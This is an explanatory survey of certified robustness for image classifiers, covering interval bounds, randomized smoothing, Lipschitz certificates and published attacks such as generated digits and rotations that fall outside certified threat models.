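# Failures of certified-robust classifiers outside and inside the certified threat model

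## What a robustness certificate guarantees

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, represented as a list of numbers, and outputs one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the numbers through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions to compute a score for each label, then output the label with the highest score. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier gives the same label to a particular picture and to every picture in a stated set around it. Usually that set contains all pictures within some small distance of the original.

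Because neural networks are easy to fool, researchers developed robustness certificates, which prove that no change within a stated set will alter a classifier's answer for a given image. Certified classifiers still fail in published experiments, even though the proofs are correct. Some failures come from changes outside the stated set, such as a rotation, fog or a patch stuck onto the image. Others come from changes inside the set that alter the image so much that people would give it a different label, while the classifier keeps the old one, as the proof guarantees.

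### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually by very little, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change can be too small to see on a screen. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two groups. Biggio and colleagues studied it as a security problem and showed that a deliberately chosen change could let an input evade a trained classifier. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". Such changes almost never arise by chance, but finding them with a computer takes little computation.

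The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked inputs. It gives measured robustness but no proof, because tests show only that known attacks failed. Such evidence has a poor record. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, describe one defence that attackers broke within five days and seven defences from a single conference that were all broken by one group of researchers. A certificate guarantees that the attacks it covers will fail, including those nobody has invented yet.

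Before anyone can prove that no attack works, they have to settle what counts as an attack. A threat model is the set of changes to an input that, by assumption, an attacker can make. Papers also speak of a perturbation set, which is any precisely defined set of changed inputs. It could be a range of rotations, or everything that some generative model can output. In most of the literature it is a ball in one of the Lp norms, a family of measures for the size of a change:

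- the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- the L0 norm is the number of values that changed at all.

If an attacker brightens one pixel by 0.3, darkens another by 0.4 and leaves the rest unchanged, the change has L-infinity size 0.4, L2 size 0.5 and L0 size 2. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so a size of 8/255 means eight steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. A radius means little without its norm, because a change that is small in one norm can be large in another.

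A robustness certificate of radius r for a classifier f at an input x is a proof that f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within distance r of x, measured in a given norm. The distance r is the certified radius, and the set of all such x′ is the certified ball.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives practical reasons for certifying over Lp balls: attacks in Lp norms are easy to construct, they work on many kinds of system, and the size of a change in these norms roughly matches intuition about what people notice. The last reason assumes that a small enough change leaves the true label alone. The true label is the class that people assign to the input as it now stands, and papers often call its source the oracle. The definition of a certificate includes no check of this assumption.

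### Interval bound propagation on two pixels

A two-pixel image with brightnesses x1 and x2 can show how a certificate works. The classifier computes the score 2·x1 − 3·x2 and answers A if the score is positive and B otherwise. At the input (0.6, 0.2), the score is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. This is the margin, the amount the score would have to fall for the answer to change.

Now suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, which is an L-infinity threat model of radius 0.1. There are infinitely many possible changes, so interval bound propagation calculates lower and upper bounds instead of trying each one. The first pixel lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, so 2·x1 lies between 1.0 and 1.4, and 3·x2 between 0.3 and 0.9. The score is lowest when the first term is smallest and the second is largest, which gives 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. This is positive, so the answer is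 A for every allowed change, which completes the certificate.

A shorter calculation gives the same result. Changing each pixel by 0.1 can reduce the margin by at most 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, which is less than the margin of 0.6. This argument works up to an L-infinity radius of 0.6 / 5 = 0.12.

A real network repeats the calculation layer by layer. For a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, the outputs lie in a box centred at W·x that extends |W|·ε to either side, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights and ε is the radius. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives this rule and credits the method to Gowal and colleagues (2019). Between such layers, many networks apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying it to both ends of each interval gives the interval for the next layer. With more than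 two classes, the last step compares the original answer with every rival. Formally, according to Raghunathan and colleagues, the network is certifiably robust at an input if each rival's largest possible lead over the correct class is below zero.

The bounds are safe but often too wide. Suppose a network computes u = x1 + x2 and v = x1 − x2 in one layer, and u − v in the next. Over the same ball, u lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and v between 0.2 and 0.6, so interval arithmetic bounds u − v between 0.0 and 0.8. But u − v equals 2·x2, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The computed interval is too wide because the method treats u and v as if they could take their extreme values independently. If the classifier answered A whenever u − v was positive, its answer would be constant on the whole ball, but the method could not certify it because the computed lower bound is zero.

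A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is vulnerable. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two certification methods on one adversarially trained network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at L-infinity radius 0.1. An attack succeeded on 9% of the test images. A method based on linear programming, which is related to interval bounds but tighter, certified none of the images. Their own method, based on semidefinite programming, tracks some of the dependence between values and certified 82%. For the remaining images, roughly 9%, the attack failed but neither method could prove that the network was robust.

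Exact methods either find a change to the input that flips the answer or prove that none exists. For common networks, though, this problem is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues explain, and the running time becomes impractical on large ones. So most people who want certificates accept conservative bounds and tighten them by adding a term to the training objective that rewards narrow output intervals.

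### Two gaps in a correct proof

To give the toy classifier a task, let the true label be A when the larger of the two brightnesses exceeds 0.55, and B otherwise. A then means "this picture contains a bright pixel". For the input (0.6, 0.2), the true label is A, the classifier outputs A, and the certificate of radius 0.1 is valid.

Swapping the two pixels gives the picture (0.2, 0.6), which still contains a bright pixel, so the true label is still A. The score is now 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4, so the classifier answers B. This is consistent with the certificate, because each pixel has changed by 0.4 and the certified ball only allows changes of up to 0.1. An input is a sensitivity adversarial example if the change that produced it alters the classifier's answer but not the true label. Ordinary adversarial examples are of this kind. The certificate rules them out within its ball but guarantees nothing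 outside it, even when a person would see hardly any change, as when the bright spot moves by one pixel.

Dimming the first pixel from 0.6 to 0.52 and leaving the second at 0.2 is a change of size 0.08, well within the ball. The larger brightness is now below 0.55, so the true label is no longer A. The score is 1.04 − 0.6 = 0.44, and the classifier still answers A, as the certificate guarantees. The dimmed picture is an invariance adversarial example, an input changed so that its true label changes but the classifier's answer does not.

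Adjusting the radius does not help much. The true label changes at a distance of 0.05 from the original picture, but the classifier's answer stays the same out to 0.12. Any certificate with a radius above 0.05 therefore forces an error somewhere in its ball, and a larger radius forces more errors. A radius below 0.05 would exclude those errors but still leave the swapped picture unprotected. Covering the swapped picture takes a radius of 0.4, and that ball also contains (0.2, 0.2), which has no bright pixel and so belongs to class B. No L-infinity ball around this input contains the swap and excludes every picture of class B.

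A certificate can also be valid when the classifier's answer is wrong. At (0.3, 0.1) the score is 0.3 and the classifier answers A, but the true label is B. The certificate is still valid, with a radius of 0.3 / 5 = 0.06. Brau and colleagues note that certification shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and that certifying correctness would require the true label at the moment of use. Cullen and colleagues object to the common description of a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They argue that it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and that if the original input is itself an adversarial example, that different answer may be the right one. Their extreme case is a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class, so that every picture receives a worthless certificate. When an attacker deliberately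 builds an input that receives a wrong label with a valid certificate, the certificate is called spoofed.

### Randomized smoothing

Interval bounds depend on the network's internal structure and tend to widen with each layer. As of 2019, no certification method of that family had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed it as a provable defence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then proved the guarantee that is now standard in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

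The method starts from any ordinary classifier, called the base classifier. To classify a picture, it makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value of each copy, runs the base classifier on each one, and returns the class with the most votes. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), with a standard deviation σ that the user picks in advance. This whole voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it but not to the base classifier on its own.

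Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer at every input within the L2 distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

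This works because moving the picture a little moves the whole cloud of noisy copies a little, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote can change only by a limited amount. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case for two classes. Among all base classifiers that give class A 99% of the votes at the original picture, A's share falls fastest for the one that divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement. After a move of length d, that share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. In the example, it falls from 99% to about 91% at a distance of 0.5, to about 63% at 1.0, and to 50% at 1.16, where the certificate ends. For any actual network that starts at 99%, A's share is at least this high at each distance.

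The radius R is provably the largest that can be certified from the vote shares alone. For every change longer than R, there is some base classifier with the same vote shares whose smoothed answer flips. The set that Gaussian smoothing can certify from this information is therefore exactly an L2 ball. Its shape comes from the noise, which is the same in every direction, and does not depend on the image's content.

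In practice nobody can compute pA exactly, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and pick the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on a large number of fresh copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on pA that is wrong with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001, and take one minus this bound as the upper bound on pB.
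4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

A smoothing certificate holds with high probability, whereas an interval certificate holds with certainty. Sampling also caps the certified radius. Even if all n noisy copies receive the same class, the lower bound on pA is only α^(1/n), which is slightly less than 1, so the radius cannot exceed σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the cap is about 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000, so 1,000 times as many copies raise it only about 2.5 times. A base classifier that returned A for every possible image would have an infinite true radius, but its certified radius with 100,000 copies would still be only 1.91.

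More noise raises the cap on the certified radius, but it also makes objects harder for the base classifier to recognise. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 length of about 194, compared with the certified radius of 1.16 in the example. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images, but accuracy on unaltered images was still lower at large radii. Their ImageNet classifier for radius 0.5 was right on 67% of unaltered images, and the one for radius 3.0 on 44%. The sampling is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

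### Lipschitz certificates

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L times d. If L is known, the margin gives a certificate. The toy score 2·x1 − 3·x2 has an L2 Lipschitz constant of √(2² + 3²), about 3.61, so an input with a score of 0.6 must move an L2 distance of at least 0.6 / 3.61, or about 0.17, before its score can reach zero. For a network with several class scores, Brau and colleagues give the L2 radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 · L. Calculating it takes one run of the network and no sampling.

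Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid L, but for an ordinary network this L is so large that the certified radius is almost zero. Researchers therefore build networks whose layers each have a constant of at most 1, for instance by using weight matrices that rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, and then train them to have large margins between the scores. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph and show that a large margin alone does not indicate robustness. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 on the photograph, but the margin can fall to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a constant of 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image.

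Smoothing is a special case. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the vote share of a class gives a function with Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier, and the radius formula in the previous section follows from this.

### Rounding errors

In the toy example, the certificate is true but covers the wrong set of pictures. A certificate can also be false, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that rounding can make the computed radius slightly larger than the real one, and they searched the region between the two for inputs that the classifier labels differently. Against linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, where the success rate should be zero, they succeeded on up to 23% of images when ordinary software measured the size of the change, and on up to 0.16% when they bounded its exact size. For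 a small neural network trained in the usual way, a standard solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images for which they already had a counterexample. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not solve the problem, since they could construct a linear classifier that failed even with 0.1 subtracted. A fix that works is to carry an interval containing the rounding error through every step of the calculation and report its lower end, which reduced the attack's success rate to zero on random linear classifiers. Software design can cause larger errors than rounding. Brau and colleagues describe a common routine that approaches the Lipschitz constant from below, so stopping it early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. Careful programming can remove all of these implementation faults without changing the theory.

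### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Papers summarise a classifier by its certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Some also report the average certified radius, the mean over the test set with wrongly classified inputs counted as zero. For example, suppose that out of five test images, three receive the right label with radii of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, one receives a wrong label with a radius of 0.9, and one receives no certificate. Certified accuracy is then 60% at radius 0.2 and 40% at radius 0.4, and the average certified radius is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 5 = 0.32.

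"Correctly" here refers to the original test image. The count uses the label at the centre of the ball for every point in it, so the toy input (0.6, 0.2) is a success at radius 0.1 even though the classifier is wrong at (0.52, 0.2).

The usual test sets are ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Cohen and colleagues note that an L2 change of 1.0 can alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The best recent L2 results come from three papers. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales Lipschitz networks to two billion parameters. The other two use smoothing. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) first cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and trains the classifier on the cases where the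 cleaning goes most wrong. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) merges the cleaning and the classifying into a single network.

| Test set | L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Type of certificate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% | Lipschitz | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 73.4% | smoothing | Lei and colleagues |
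| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 68.6% | Lipschitz | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% | Lipschitz | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 62.8% | smoothing | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 46.6% | smoothing | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% | Lipschitz | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74% | smoothing | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
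| ImageNet | 1.0 | 64% | smoothing | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4% | Lipschitz | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 29% | smoothing | Hedayatnia and colleagues |

Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen substantially since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Lei and colleagues, using 500 images, reached 64.0% at radius 0.5 and 51.2% at 1.0. The newest smoothing numbers need some caution because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so sampling error alone is around nine percentage points either way. On CIFAR-10 the gains are less clear. In the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues, a 2019 smoothing method called SmoothAdv still leads at radius 0.25, with 74.9%, and at 0.5, with 63.4%, but Lei and colleagues list the same method at 68% and 54%.

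The two ImageNet entries at radius 1.0 give a rough idea of how much certified accuracy is currently lost when the guarantee doesn't rely on sampling. Certified accuracy is 22.4% without sampling and 64% with it. The Lipschitz network that reaches 22.4% classifies only 41.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 57.0% for the same design trained for the smaller radius of 36/255.

All of these figures are for the L2 norm. L-infinity benchmarks commonly use radii of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that, at 8/255, Lipschitz-based methods outperform training methods for ordinary ReLU networks.

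## Generated digits that certified networks misread

Certified accuracy is measured on a fixed set of test images, but an attacker can use images that are not based on any of them. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to generate new handwritten digits and searched for ones that people could read but certified classifiers misclassified. They illustrate the threat with a stop sign. To fool a car, an attacker could put stickers on an existing sign or make a new one in a slightly different font or size that drivers would still recognise.

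A generated digit that the network misreads is an unrestricted adversarial example, meaning any image that people would assign to one class and the classifier assigns to another. The definition doesn't require an original image, a norm or a radius, and it includes ordinary adversarial examples, where the image lies close to a known one.

### Searching for a misread digit

A slightly altered picture of a 4 is presumably still a 4, but an attacker who generates an image from scratch needs another way to know its true label. Song and colleagues took the label from the network that generated the image, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image, while a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. In their version, the generator also takes the intended digit as input, and an auxiliary classifier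 learns to recognise which digit an image shows.

Let g(z, y) be the image that the generator draws from latent code z when asked for digit y. The attack keeps y fixed, picks a random starting code z⁰, and adjusts z in small steps to reduce a weighted sum of three terms:

- The first term is −log f(t | g(z, y)), where f(t | x) is the attacked network's confidence that image x belongs to a wrong class t. It shrinks as the network becomes surer of the wrong answer.
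- The second is the average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) over all coordinates i of the code. It is zero while every coordinate stays within ε of its starting value, and without it the search might produce the same image every time.
- The third is −log c(y | g(z, y)), where c is the auxiliary classifier's confidence in the intended digit. It discourages the search from drifting to images of some other digit.

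If the network still classifies the digit correctly after a set number of steps, the search restarts from a new random code. Small changes to the code can be enough to cause an error because the effects of changing its many coordinates add up in the score, just as two pixel changes of 0.1 together lowered the toy classifier's score by 0.5.

For the certified networks, Song and colleagues counted any wrong digit as a success and set the weight of the third term to zero, so the auxiliary classifier did not guide these searches. Only the generator kept the images looking like the intended digit. The researchers then had people check the labels.

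### The test on two certified networks

Both targets were MNIST classifiers with certificates at L-infinity radius 0.1, and their creators supplied the trained weights. One came from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, in work that preceded their semidefinite-programming paper, and the other from Wong and Kolter. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 misread images per digit for each network. Five paid workers labelled every image and could answer that it showed no digit. The majority vote counted as the true label. On real MNIST images, the majority vote matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

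The workers agreed with the intended digit on 86.6% of the images made against the network of Raghunathan and colleagues, which has a certificate proving that no attack within radius 0.1 can succeed on more than 35.0% of real images. For the network of Wong and Kolter, the workers agreed on 88.8% of the images, and the certified limit at the same radius is 5.8%.

The new attack's 88.8% success rate cannot be compared directly with the 5.8% limit on attacks within the certified radius, because the two percentages have different denominators. The 5.8% is a share of real MNIST images. Wong and Kolter's network is certifiably correct on 94.2% of them, so an attack within the radius can succeed on at most the remaining 5.8%. The 88.8% is the share of generated images, all already misread by the network, that people accepted as the intended digit. The search kept only misread images, so the figure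 would be the same whether one random start in two led to a misread digit or one in ten thousand. The experiment therefore establishes that legible, misread digits exist in large numbers and that a simple search finds them, but not how common they are among all the digits the generator can produce.

The digit 1 was much harder to generate. People accepted only 48.3% of the intended 1s for the first network and 57.3% for the second, compared with 80.8% and 81.4% of the intended 7s, the next lowest rates. Without the 1s, the overall rates would rise to 90.8% and 92.3%. The 1s probably did badly because the search selects images on which the generator and classifier disagree, and either can be wrong. If the generator produces something closer to a 7 when given the label 1, a classifier that outputs 7 is not wrong. Song and colleagues argue that the classifier is usually the one at fault, because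 a generator that expands a short code into many pixels should be less sensitive to small changes than a classifier that reduces many pixels to ten scores. They prove only part of this, and only for linear functions with independent random weights. But for the digit 1, people judged the generator wrong about half the time.

An attacker could also fool these networks by changing real images by more than the certified radius. Song and colleagues tried this with a standard attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction most increases the classifier's error. PGD needed a radius of 0.31 to fool the first network 86.0% of the time and a radius of 0.2 to fool the second 83.5% of the time. They then showed people an attack image next to an unaltered MNIST image and asked which was the attack. For the first network, people picked correctly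 92.9% of the time with PGD images and 76.8% with generated ones. For the second, they did so 87.6% and 78.2% of the time. The generated digits were therefore harder to spot than the PGD images, but people still identified them well above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why the certificates do not apply

If a network correctly classifies a real 4 with a certified radius of 0.1, it must also classify every image within 0.1 of it as a 4. So every generated 4 that the network misclassifies must lie outside the certified balls of all the real 4s. This is expected because shifting a pen stroke sideways by one pixel can turn black pixels white, a change ten times the radius, so two people's 4s will almost never fall within the same ball.

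The network's owner could compute a certificate for the generated image, but it would only prove that the network gives nearby images the same wrong answer. Song and colleagues say they did not break the certified defences, because they assumed a different threat model. They attribute the failures to a change in the distribution of inputs, since training on images from one source does not guarantee good performance on images from another. High certified accuracy on MNIST test images therefore does not rule out errors on generated digits.

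### Images made against a different network

A second experiment avoids the problem with the denominator. Song and colleagues generated digits that fooled the adversarially trained Madry network, kept those that people had labelled as intended, and tested other classifiers on them. The selection did not depend on these other classifiers, so their accuracy is an ordinary score on a fixed set. In one version of the attack, the search could also change each pixel of the generated image by up to 0.3.

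| Classifier | Real test images | Generated digits | Generated digits with added pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, certified | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Wong and Kolter, certified | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

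Wong and Kolter's network has the largest drop in accuracy, 35.2 percentage points, from 98.2% to 63.0%. This drop occurs on generated digits whose pixels were also changed by up to three times the certified radius, so it combines a new image with an ordinary attack outside that radius. On generated digits without these pixel changes, the same network loses 13.9 points. Both certified networks lose more on these unaltered digits than the three uncertified networks, which lose between 4.4 and 6.6 points. The certified networks' robustness to small pixel changes did not carry over to unfamiliar handwriting, but this comparison does not show that certification causes the weakness, because it includes only two certified networks and they are built differently from the others.

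### Photographs and diffusion models

Better generators soon made the same attack possible on photographs as well as MNIST digits. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used Style-GAN. Its generator has separate inputs for style, such as viewpoint and colour, and for noise, which controls fine detail. They altered one kind of input in small steps until a classifier gave the wrong answer, which usually took two to ten steps. The resulting images could be far from the originals in every Lp norm and still look much the same.

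Poursaeed and colleagues tested 800 such images of cars and cats on a smoothed ImageNet classifier of the type that Cohen and colleagues had certified, with noise of σ = 0.5. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% after changes to the noise inputs and 21.7% after changes to the style inputs. The true labels were fairly reliable, since in a separate check of 4,800 images, majority votes matched the intended class for 99.7% of the noise-based images and 98.7% of the style-based ones. The researchers do not specify whether the clean images were photographs or unaltered outputs of Style-GAN, so part of the drop could come from the classifier's difficulty with generated images in general. They also say the result breaks the certified defence, but that is an overstatement because they found no counterexample inside a certified ball.

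Newer attacks generate images with diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it step by step. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) adjusts the image slightly at each step to raise a classifier's confidence in the wrong class. In their ImageNet experiments, it succeeded 73.8% of the time against randomized smoothing, the highest rate of the nine attacks they compared, while PGD succeeded 36.7% of the time. However, the smoothed classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained for radius 0.5 misread a third of images without any attack, so PGD may have achieved almost nothing and part of the 73.8% may be ordinary error. In their main experiments, Huang and Tang also judged the images by automatic measures of quality and similarity, which cannot confirm the true label as the human checks did in 2018 and 2019.

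Other recent papers on diffusion attacks did not test certified classifiers. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) reports an average success rate of 70.2% against twelve defences, which had an error rate of 6.9% on unaltered images. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 62.8% against four adversarially trained networks. These attacks would probably work on many certified classifiers too, since norm-ball certificates do not rule them out, but few of the many attack papers provide direct evidence of this.

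### Certificates over the output of a generator

Poursaeed and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone could define a provable defence without a norm. One answer is to let a generator define the set. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, do this with a system called GCERT, which works in four steps:

1. Find the latent code z from which the generator G reproduces the given image.
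2. Choose a direction s in the space of codes that changes one feature, such as whether the eyes in a portrait are open. GCERT finds such directions by calculating how the generator's output responds to each latent coordinate and separating the responses into independent parts.
3. Take as the perturbation set all images G(z + δ·s) for δ between 0 and a chosen maximum. In the latent space this set is a straight line segment.
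4. Join the generator and the classifier into a single network, and prove that its answer is constant along the segment.

The last step can be exact. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it turns a straight segment into a chain of straight segments. On each piece, the lead of one class over another changes at a constant rate, so checking the two ends is enough. For example, the toy classifier has score 2·x1 − 3·x2, and a generator with one latent number z could draw the picture (0.6, 0.2 + 0.4z). Setting z = 0 gives the original picture, and larger values brighten the second pixel. The score is then 0.6 − 1.2z, which is positive for z below 0.5, so the certificate covers changes to the second pixel of up to 0.2. The L-infinity certificate covered changes only up to 0.12, because it had to allow for every kind of change rather than just one. Every picture the new certificate covers still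 contains a bright pixel, so the true label stays the same.

Yuan and colleagues applied the method to a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. Along the segments that changed hair colour, the answer provably stayed the same for 95.0% to 98.1% of the length, averaged over 100 pairs of photographs. For changes to the eyes, including added glasses, the range was 60.3% to 69.7%. They also tried to prove that a driving network's steering decision would not change when artificial fog was added to 500 road scenes. They succeeded for 96.2% of scenes with light fog and 61.7% with heavy fog. Because they used conservative bounds for this larger network, some of the failures may come from the method rather than the network.

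These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. Suppose that the toy generator instead blends the original picture into its swapped version, producing (0.6 − 0.4z, 0.2 + 0.4z). The score is now 0.6 − 2z, and the certificate covers every z below 0.3. But at z = 0.2 the picture is (0.52, 0.28), which has no bright pixel, so the correct label is B while the classifier provably outputs A. The calculation is right, but the generator is a poor model of moving a bright spot. A generator can also fail to produce some of the images that result from the real change.

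GCERT tries to prevent such gaps by retraining the generator with a penalty that makes images change gradually along a segment. The argument that a segment contains every intermediate image, and nothing else, assumes this training has worked. Yuan and colleagues checked sampled rotations, shifts and other geometric changes and found no violation, which is good evidence but not proof. They acknowledge that GCERT cannot certify changes absent from the generator's training data, and suggest adding examples of any change that worries the user. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also certifies classifiers against changes that a generator defines. It describes a mismatch between the formal set and reality as often unavoidable, and proposes that people inspect the generated changes. Learned perturbation sets for fog and colour have the same problem.

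Even with a perfect generator, GCERT would not rule out the attack of Song and colleagues, because their search can start from any latent code and move in every latent direction at once, whereas a GCERT certificate covers one direction from one image. Ruling out the attack would take a proof over the whole space of codes. Current proofs cover far less. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), generators draw a vehicle at a requested distance in images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, and each proof has to cover only a small range of distances and latent codes.

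## Rotations, shifts and other movements of pixels

An attacker can leave a certified ball by rotating an ordinary photograph a few degrees or shifting it a pixel or two, without generating a new image. Either change alters so many pixel values that the result lies far outside any norm ball small enough to be useful.

### The size of a small movement

Suppose a black image contains a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels long. Shifting the line sideways by one pixel turns 20 white pixels black and 20 black pixels white. Each of these 40 pixels changes by 1, so the shift has L-infinity size 1, L0 size 40 and L2 size √40, or about 6.3. The certified MNIST networks that Song and colleagues attacked had an L-infinity radius of only 0.1.

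A larger radius would not help. Erasing the line changes only 20 pixels, which is an L2 distance of √20, or about 4.5. Any L2 ball around the original that contains the shifted line therefore also contains the empty image. In L-infinity, a ball of radius 1 contains every image.

Rotating or shifting a real image can also move it a large Lp distance from the original. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) measured this on the MNIST test set and found an average L2 distance of 3.7 for a rotation by 5°, 7.8 for a rotation by 20°, and 8.1 for a shift by a tenth of the image's width. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) scaled, rotated and shifted every image in the CIFAR-10 test set. None of the resulting images fell inside the usual Lp threat models around their originals, although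 people would see nearly the same picture.

### Searching over angles and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested classifiers on images rotated by up to 30° in either direction and shifted by up to roughly 10% of the image size, which is three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Because only three numbers describe such an attack (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), they could try a grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every combination.

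They compared this grid search with three attacks that needed less computation. The first applied a single random movement, and the second tried ten and kept the worst. The third was a form of PGD that took 200 gradient steps, adjusting the angle and shift instead of the pixel values. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

| Test set | Training | Unaltered | One random movement | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Grid search |
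|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | adversarial, L-infinity | 98.7% | 88.0% | 51.2% | 81.2% | 1.2% |
| MNIST | random movements added | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial, L-infinity | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 33.2% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | random movements added | 90.0% | 90.9% | 79.9% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
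| ImageNet | ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 63.1% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | random movements added | 66.0% | 68.6% | 50.6% | 66.1% | 32.9% |

For classifiers with ordinary training, a grid search over combined rotations and shifts cut accuracy from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Much of the drop came from combining the movements. On MNIST, accuracy was still 90% under the worst shift alone and 71% under the worst rotation alone.

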